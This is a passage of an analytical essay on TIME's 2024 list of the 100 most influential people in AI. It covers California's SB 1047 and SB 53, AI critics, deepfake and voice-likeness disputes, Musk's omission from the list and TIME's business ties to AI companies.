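The state Senate gave Senator Scott Wiener's AI bill final approval by 29 votes to 9, according to his office's *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. The vote was on 29 August, a week before TIME published the list, so Wiener became an honoree while the bill was waiting for Governor Gavin Newsom's signature. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton supported the bill, and Anthropic said that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun opposed it.

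Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, an encyclopedia article on the bill, reports his objections that it singled out models by their size and ignored whether they were used in risky settings. Smaller models, he wrote, might be just as dangerous. Zeff (2025), in *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI’s dangers*, recalls that a group of AI developers in San Francisco threw a "Veto Party". In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, the Office of Senator Scott Wiener called the decision "a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations".

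Newsom's point about size looked stronger after December 2024, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that rivalled the best American chatbots of the time. Its training took roughly 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a thirtieth of the bill's threshold, and DeepSeek put the cost of the final run at under $6 million. SB 1047 would not have covered it. This supports a lower or more flexible threshold, but it is a poor argument for having no rule, because the bill would still have covered the next models from the largest labs.

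Wiener tried again with SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The new law kept the demand for openness and dropped most of the power to stop a release:

| | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | Required, with an edited version made public | Required and public, for developers with revenue above $500 million a year |
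| Release of a dangerous model | Forbidden if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No general ban, but a public report on the model's risks |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting of serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training compute, 30% for repeat violations | $1 million per violation |

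For a model that only just met SB 1047's threshold, 10% of the cost of training compute would have been $10 million, ten times the largest single fine under SB 53. A company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $1 million fine. Publishing a safety plan may still matter more than the fine, since journalists, employees and the attorney general can compare what a company does with what it promised.

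### Whittaker and Kak on concentrated power

Jacobs's letter reported Meredith Whittaker's alarm about a handful of powerful companies. She had left Google after helping to organise protests there, though Google denied retaliating against her. TIME's *Meredith Whittaker*, from the 2023 list, connects her job at the messaging service Signal with AI, since companies train their models on vast quantities of personal data and Signal is built to collect very little.

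Whittaker told Context, a news site, that the technology industry had too much influence over efforts to regulate AI. She expected meaningful rules to come from the people most at risk of harm, and saw privacy laws and labour organising as the best tools.

Amba Kak leads the AI Now Institute, which Whittaker co-founded. The institute argues that a few firms dominate AI because they own the computing power and data, and that companies should have to show their products are harmless before regulators have to prove them harmful. Both women had advised Khan at the FTC. These ties don't weaken their arguments, but they make Khan, Kak and Whittaker poor evidence of three separate movements against big technology companies. Editors who ask earlier honorees for names tend to find people who already know one another.

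### Luccioni on energy

Sasha Luccioni bases her criticism on measurements of how much energy AI models use. With Yacine Jernite and Emma Strubell, she ran 88 publicly available models on ten kinds of task and recorded the electricity they used. Generating text 1,000 times took 0.047 kilowatt-hours on average, while generating 1,000 images took 2.9, about 60 times as much. The least efficient image model used about half as much energy per image as charging a smartphone.

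She could test only models whose weights were public, which is a weakness because most people use commercial chatbots. In August 2025 Google published its own estimate of 0.24 watt-hours for the median text request to Gemini. The number is small, but Google chose the method and chose to report the median, and outsiders can't check how much energy long requests use.

### Mani, Johansson and Kapoor on likenesses

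In October 2023 Francesca Mani, then 14, learned that boys at her high school in Westfield, New Jersey, had used AI to make fake nude pictures of girls, including her. She and her mother began to lobby for school policies and criminal penalties. TIME put her on the list when she was 15. New Jersey made it a crime to create and share harmful deepfakes in April 2025, and Governor Phil Murphy credited Mani's campaign. The next month President Donald Trump signed the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-made ones, and gives platforms 48 hours to remove them after a complaint. Mani had campaigned for the act, but so had other victims and both parties, so her share of the credit is hard to determine.

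Scarlett Johansson's dispute with OpenAI is less clear-cut. Altman asked her in September 2023 to provide a voice for ChatGPT, and she declined. He contacted her agent again in May 2024, two days before OpenAI demonstrated a new version. One of the voices, called Sky, sounded to many people like Johansson, who had played an AI companion in the film *Her*. Altman posted one word, "her", on the day of the demonstration. Johansson said she was shocked and angry, and hired lawyers. OpenAI withdrew Sky but denied imitating Johansson, saying the voice belonged to another actress speaking naturally.

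The Washington Post then found records showing that OpenAI had hired that actress months before Altman first approached Johansson, and the actress's agent said nobody had mentioned Johansson or the film. This is good evidence that OpenAI did not clone Johansson's voice, and some evidence that it did not set out to copy her. It doesn't settle the matter, because an American appeals court held in 1988 that an advertiser can be liable for deliberately hiring a singer to sound like Bette Midler. Altman's post encouraged the comparison, whatever the casting directors had intended. Johansson never sued, so no court has ruled on the dispute.

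The Bollywood actor Anil Kapoor went to court, and on 20 September 2023 the Delhi High Court ordered 16 defendants to stop using his name, image, voice and catchphrase "jhakaas" (roughly, "fantastic") for commercial gain, including through AI. The judge made this interim order without hearing the defendants. It protected Kapoor quickly but is a weaker precedent than a judgment after a full trial.

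### Where the critics and the safety researchers agree

Barnes, Kak and Luccioni differ little on outside scrutiny. Barnes wants independent tests of models, Kak wants companies to carry the burden of proof, and Luccioni needs data that only the companies have. SB 1047 showed that such overlap could produce a coalition. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members worry about digital copies of themselves, urged Newsom to sign the bill, which addressed weapons and cyberattacks.

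They disagree about which harms to address first. Whittaker and Kak start with what companies already do to workers and to people whose data they collect, as did Timnit Gebru and the other ethics critics who were on the 2023 list but not the 2024 one. Bengio and Leike worry most about systems more capable than today's. Kelly's broad definition of safety covered both kinds of harm, but they need different remedies. Testing whether a model can help make a virus would not help a girl in Mani's position, for example, and a privacy law would not replace that test. An agency with a fixed number of inspectors, or a funder with a fixed budget such as Open Philanthropy, has to choose which harms to prioritize.

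Legislators found the present harms easier to act on. Newsom signed two laws protecting performers from unauthorised digital copies on 17 September 2024, 12 days before he vetoed SB 1047. The House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act by 409 votes to 2. These laws addressed harms with identifiable victims and put very little burden on the AI labs, which probably explains more of their success than any judgement about which dangers are greater.

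### What happened to the officials

| Official | Position in September 2024 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Thierry Breton | European commissioner | Resigned on 16 September 2024 |
| Gina Raimondo | US Secretary of Commerce | Left in January 2025 |
| Arati Prabhakar | White House science director | Left in January 2025 |
| Lina Khan | Chair of the FTC | Lost the chair on 20 January 2025 and soon left the commission |
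| Elizabeth Kelly | Director of the US AI Safety Institute | Left in February 2025 |
| Martin Heinrich | US senator | Won re-election in November 2024 |
| Scott Wiener | California state senator | Saw SB 53 become law in September 2025 |
| Amandeep Singh Gill | UN technology envoy | Still in post in 2026 |
| Sarah Cardell | Chief executive of the CMA | Still in post in March 2026 |

Five of the nine officials had left office within about five months. Four of those departures resulted from one American election, so they reflect American politics more than the behavior of officials in general. Staying in office did not guarantee progress. After an AI summit in Delhi in 2026, Gill admitted in Devex's *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* that the many simultaneous discussions had left regulation fragmented.

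Whether the policymakers' work lasted depended largely on its legal form. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order, on which TIME had based much of its case for Prabhakar, Kelly and Raimondo. Raimondo's chip subsidies rested on an act of Congress and signed contracts, and much of that money remained in place after she left office.

The bill to authorise Kelly's institute never passed. She joined Anthropic, one of the companies whose models the institute had tested. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and directed it towards national security risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Britain had already turned its own AI Safety Institute into the AI Security Institute in February. Both governments therefore kept testing for the dangers that worry safety researchers, but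 no longer focused on the present harms in Kelly's definition, such as harms to privacy.

Breton resigned on the date printed on the cover of TIME's special issue. He accused the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, of asking France to replace him as its candidate for the next Commission. The AI Act stayed in force after he left, although in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying its rules for high-risk uses. Henna Virkkunen took over the technology portfolio, and *The Europeans who made Time magazine’s most influential people in AI* (Desmarais, 2025) lists her among the 2025 honorees. She was the third commissioner on the list in three years, after Vestager and Breton.

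## The response: Musk's absence, the celebrities and TIME's business ties

Most of the public argument about the 2024 list was about Elon Musk's absence. In 2023 TIME had listed him as head of xAI, the AI lab he had founded that summer, and Rouse, writing for a Princeton research centre, said he was on that year's cover. By September 2024 xAI had raised $6 billion and its chatbot, Grok, was competing with ChatGPT. TIME left him out and gave Scarlett Johansson a prominent place on a cover that combined photos of 18 honorees.

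### How big the uproar was

Herzlich wrote in the New York Post that the omission had "led to an uproar on social media". Her evidence was two posts on X by people she did not name. One person claimed that everyone on the list, if asked, "would say Elon should be on this list". The other accused TIME of bias and a "personal vendetta". The story was online by 6 September, when the news aggregator AllSides posted it as *Time snubs Elon Musk from 100 most influential people in AI* (2024) and labelled it "From the Right". Breitbart, a right-wing news site, made the same complaint.

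Other outlets then repeated it. IBTimes UK (2024) reused both posts and added a third, from a user who was surprised by the omission because his car drives itself. The Express Tribune (2024), a Pakistani newspaper, reported a "widespread controversy" and got the list's publication date wrong by three days. The gaming editor who wrote TweakTown's *TIME's most 100 influential people in AI list doesn't include Elon Musk* made the complaint himself.

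These articles are very little evidence of an uproar. None of the reporters gave a count of posts, views or replies, and several articles relied on the same two posts, so together those provide about as much evidence as one article. More than three people probably objected, since Musk owns X and had almost 200 million followers there.

### Why TIME left Musk out

TIME has not explained why it left Musk off the list. Jacobs's 2024 letter does not mention him, and the spokesperson who answered the Post talked only about disclosures of business interests. None of the reports quotes a reply from Musk. Readers can only infer a reason from who else was on the list and what TIME did afterwards.

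TIME's other choices are some evidence against the political vendetta that users alleged, although the timing fits their suspicion, since Musk had endorsed Donald Trump on 13 July. TIME's Innovators that year included Palmer Luckey, the founder of the weapons company Anduril, who had helped host a fundraiser for Trump in June. TIME had also made Musk its Person of the Year in 2021, under the same owner. TIME's *The 100 Most Influential People in AI 2025* (2025) lists him among the Leaders again, months after he worked in Trump's government, though he had fallen out with Trump by then, which weakens this evidence. He was on the cover again that December, when the magazine honoured the people who built AI, as Fortune's *Time names the Architects of AI as its 2025 Person of the Year* (2025) reported.

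Leaving someone off the list is a poor way to punish them, because a place on it isn't a reward. Editors who disliked Musk could instead have listed and criticised him. Perrigo did roughly that in TIME's *Elon Musk* (2026), which reports that people had used Grok to make sexual images of women and children without consent, and that xAI had fallen to seventh of nine companies in a nonprofit's safety ranking.

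It is easier to argue that TIME had a commercial motive for omitting Musk, but the same motive would have applied to several people it listed. Salesforce, the software company run by TIME's owner, Marc Benioff, had invested in Anthropic, and TIME had a licensing agreement with OpenAI, which Musk was suing. Both labs compete with xAI. Yet TIME also listed Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft, one of Salesforce's most direct competitors, and Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai, whose companies compete with Anthropic and OpenAI. Salesforce still held its stake in Anthropic when TIME restored Musk in 2025. By 2026, TIME had disclosed that Benioff was an investor in SpaceX, which had merged with xAI.

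The preference for new names better explains Musk's absence, because it accounts for most of the people dropped from the list. The 2024 list also left out Robin Li of Baidu, whom the Daily Tribune had named alongside Musk in 2023, and the heads of Cohere and Hugging Face.

It can't be the whole explanation, though. The editors made exceptions for people they considered essential, including the heads of two of xAI's main rivals, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. When they dropped a company's head, they often chose a colleague instead, but none of the 2024 Leaders or Innovators worked for xAI.

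Perhaps the editors thought that xAI still trailed its competitors. In the summer of 2024, only paying subscribers to X could use the chatbot Grok. Musk announced Colossus, xAI's huge supercomputer, just three days before the list appeared, too late to affect the selection. But Musk also had influence outside xAI. He had co-founded OpenAI, was suing it, and on 26 August endorsed SB 1047, Scott Wiener's AI safety bill.

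The most likely explanation for Musk's absence is that TIME wanted new people and rated xAI below the labs whose heads it kept. Nobody outside the magazine can rule out that personal dislike was the deciding factor, but it isn't needed to explain the omission.

### Johansson, Kapoor and Brownlee

According to Herzlich, X users also questioned the inclusion of Johansson, Anil Kapoor and the YouTube technology reviewer Marques Brownlee, none of whom builds AI.

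In TIME's *Scarlett Johansson* (2024), Chow argues that her quarrel with OpenAI over the voice called Sky made her the company's most prominent public critic. He cites the backlash from users and the reaction of Senator Brian Schatz, who called for legal protection of people's voices and images and co-introduced an AI bill the next month. The bill is weak evidence, because it aimed to teach the public to recognise things like deepfakes and would have given Johansson no new right over her voice. A better argument is that hardly anyone else on the list could have made a leading lab withdraw a feature so quickly. OpenAI withdrew Sky within about a week of demonstrating it, after her lawyers had written to the company.

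Dawn's *TIME honours Scarlett Johansson, Anil Kapoor for fighting against AI imitations* discusses the two actors' cases together. Kapoor's influence depends on whether others could bring similar cases, and some did so successfully. The actor Jackie Shroff won an order in Delhi in May 2024, and the singer Arijit Singh won one against AI copies of his voice in Mumbai that July. But Amitabh Bachchan had already obtained a broad order in 2022 protecting his name, image and voice, so Kapoor was extending an existing legal strategy to AI.

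Even people who welcomed Anil Kapoor's inclusion were unsure of the reason for it. BTW Media's *The 10 most surprising inclusions in Time's AI 100 list* (2024) described him as exploring AI in filmmaking, which is nearly the opposite of going to court to stop it. In a post quoted in NDTV's *Anil Kapoor On Time's 100 Most Influential People In AI List* (2024), Kapoor said he was grateful to be among "the visionaries shaping the future of Artificial Intelligence".

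The argument for including Brownlee is his audience. NewsX's *Who is Marques Brownlee* (2024) credits him with more than 19 million subscribers and interviews with Musk, Zuckerberg and Bill Gates. In April 2024 he called the AI Pin, a wearable assistant from the start-up Humane, the worst product he had ever reviewed. People in the technology industry argued over whether one reviewer should be able to ruin a company. Humane stopped selling the pin in February 2025 and sold most of its assets to HP for $116 million. But other reviewers had also disliked the pin, and it probably would have failed without his review.

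Whether Johansson, Brownlee and Kapoor belong on the list depends on what influence means. If it means building AI, they don't belong, but neither do Lina Khan, Wiener, Francesca Mani and most of the other officials and campaigners. Few of the people who objected to Johansson seem to have objected to Wiener. If influence includes shaping how the public and the law treat AI, Johansson has a respectable claim, Brownlee a smaller one and Kapoor perhaps the smallest. TIME clearly intended the broader meaning, since one of its four headings is Shapers.

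The broader meaning also makes it harder to defend leaving out Musk. If the list were limited to engineers and lab heads, an editor could argue that xAI was a year old and behind its rivals. But the broader meaning also counts public argument, lawsuits and pressure on legislators. Musk had used all three, and he had a far larger audience than Johansson or Brownlee.

### TIME's business ties

Marc Benioff and his wife Lynne bought TIME in 2018 and own it personally, not through Salesforce. Jacobs disclosed alongside the 2023 list that both the Benioffs and Salesforce had invested in AI companies. TIME itself signed agreements with three AI companies in the summer before the 2024 list.

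| Date | Tie | Honorees from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2018 | Benioff, the head of Salesforce, co-owns TIME | Clara Shih (2023), Silvio Savarese (2024), Adam Evans (2025) |
| 27 June 2024 | Licensing agreement with OpenAI | Sam Altman and Mira Murati (2024) |
| June 2024 | ElevenLabs provides AI narration of articles | Piotr Dabkowski (2024), Mati Staniszewski (2025) |
| 30 July 2024 | Revenue-sharing agreement with Perplexity | Aravind Srinivas (2024) |
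| 16 September 2024 | Cognizant and Northern Data sponsor a TIME100 dinner | Ravi Kumar S of Cognizant (2025) |
| 17–19 September 2024 | Talks and a special print edition at Dreamforce, Salesforce's conference | Savarese (2024) |

OpenAI's *Strategic Content Partnership with TIME* (2024) announced a multi-year deal that gave the company access to 101 years of TIME's articles. According to VentureBeat's *Time Magazine partners with OpenAI and ElevenLabs* (2024), OpenAI could train its models on the articles and use them in ChatGPT's answers, with links back to TIME. In return, TIME got access to OpenAI's technology to develop products. ElevenLabs, which makes artificial voices, had been testing its audio player with TIME since 2023. ElevenLabs' *TIME brings conversational AI to journalism* describes how the company later helped build TIME AI, a tool that lets readers talk to an AI about the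 magazine's journalism.

Tobitt (2024), in *Perplexity to share ad revenue with signed-up publishers after flurry of criticism*, reported that TIME was one of the first partners of Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine. TIME would earn a share of the advertising revenue when Perplexity's answers drew on its articles, and its staff would get a year's free use of the paid product. Five weeks later, TIME included Perplexity's chief executive on the list.

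TIME also used the list for events. It announced that Amba Kak and Elizabeth Kelly would speak at the dinner in San Francisco. It planned talks at Dreamforce with Kak, Sasha Luccioni and Daniela Amodei, whose company had received money from Salesforce. TIME also gave Dreamforce attendees a special edition of the issue.

TIME disclosed these ties. Jacobs wrote in his letter that media companies "like TIME" were forming partnerships with AI companies. The spokesperson told the Post that TIME had added a disclosure wherever the list mentioned a company backed by Salesforce Ventures, Salesforce's investment arm. TIME also told readers in Savarese's profile that its owner runs Salesforce, and in Johansson's that it had an agreement with OpenAI.

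Johansson's profile also casts doubt on a claim in the Post. Herzlich wrote that Salesforce was a major investor in both Anthropic and OpenAI. TIME's stated policy would have required the profile to disclose a Salesforce stake in OpenAI, but the note there mentions only the licensing agreement. Herzlich probably confused the two labs' relationships with Salesforce. IBTimes UK added another error by writing that TIME itself had invested in Anthropic. Herzlich also left out two relevant deals with OpenAI, TIME's own and that of News Corp, which owns the New York Post. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unveils Content Deal With Time Magazine* reports that News Corp had signed a similar agreement in May.

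The ties give TIME a motive to favour some companies, but they are weak evidence that it did. Altman would have been on any such list. Srinivas and Dabkowski are less obvious choices, but each ran or had co-founded a well-known start-up, and TIME may have signed with those start-ups for the same reason it listed their founders. Salesforce's presence looks more suspicious. It had someone on each of the first three lists, while nobody from Oracle, SAP or IBM, which sell software to many of the same customers, was among the Leaders or Innovators in 2024. The timing also looks bad for Cognizant, which sponsored the dinner in 2024. In 2025 its chief executive became the only head of an IT-services company among the Leaders.

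However, ten weeks after OpenAI and TIME signed their deal, Perrigo gave a full paragraph of Altman's profile to the case against him. The same list honoured Johansson, Helen Toner and Daniel Kokotajlo, all of whom had publicly attacked OpenAI or its chief executive. The deal evidently did not stop TIME from publishing criticism of OpenAI, but it could still have secured a place on the list, since a company may be happy to see its chief scientist named among the 100 most influential people even if the profile is critical.

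To find out whether TIME's business ties affected its choices, a researcher would have to check many comparable companies to see whether those that invested in AI with Benioff, advertised with TIME or signed a contract with it were more likely to appear on the list. A list of the people TIME considered and rejected would make that much easier. The disclosures help readers judge a profile, but they don't show who would have been listed instead of Savarese.

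### The quieter responses

Most other coverage came from organisations and communities connected to someone on the list. NIST, the American standards agency that housed Kelly's institute, published *TIME Recognizes Elizabeth Kelly as one of the 100 most influential people* (2024). The University of Toronto (2024) congratulated its graduate Ilya Sutskever and quoted Perrigo's rather sceptical remark about the safety-minded labs that preceded Sutskever's. Salesforce's *A Global Voice in AI* still presents Savarese's place on the list as a credential, alongside his 2026 appointment to the UN's scientific panel on AI.

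In India, Outlook Business' *Ashwini Vaishnaw, Anil Kapoor are Among Time Magazine’s 100 Most Influential People* (2024) counted 15 honorees who were Indian or of Indian origin. They included Pichai, Nadella, Vaishnaw, who was India's information technology minister, and Nandan Nilekani, a co-founder of the software company Infosys. People of Color in Tech's *TIME100 AI* (2024) similarly picked out the Black honorees.

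Warwick (2024), writing for the Apple news site iMore in *TIME names the 100 most influential people in AI*, pointed out that Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, was also missing and that Apple had one honoree, John Giannandrea, against Google's six. He took this as a sign that industry commentators thought Apple was a step behind in AI, and did not accuse TIME of a vendetta against Cook. He had a point about Apple, which delayed its main improvements to the voice assistant Siri in March 2025. But the count is poor evidence, because one of Google's six was the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whom TIME presented as an author.

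AI researchers seem to have written almost nothing about how good the list was. There also appears to be no substantial assessment of it on LessWrong or the Effective Altruism Forum, where people who work on AI safety discuss many other topics. The year before, safety organisations, like universities, had publicised the inclusion of people connected to them. CHAI's *100 Most Influential People in AI* (2023), published by Stuart Russell's research centre at Berkeley, announced that he and Dan Hendrycks were on that year's list.

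The first list seems to have drawn milder comment, although its cover also featured a celebrity, the musician Grimes. KDnuggets' *Time 100 AI* called the list a snapshot of how the mainstream media saw the field.
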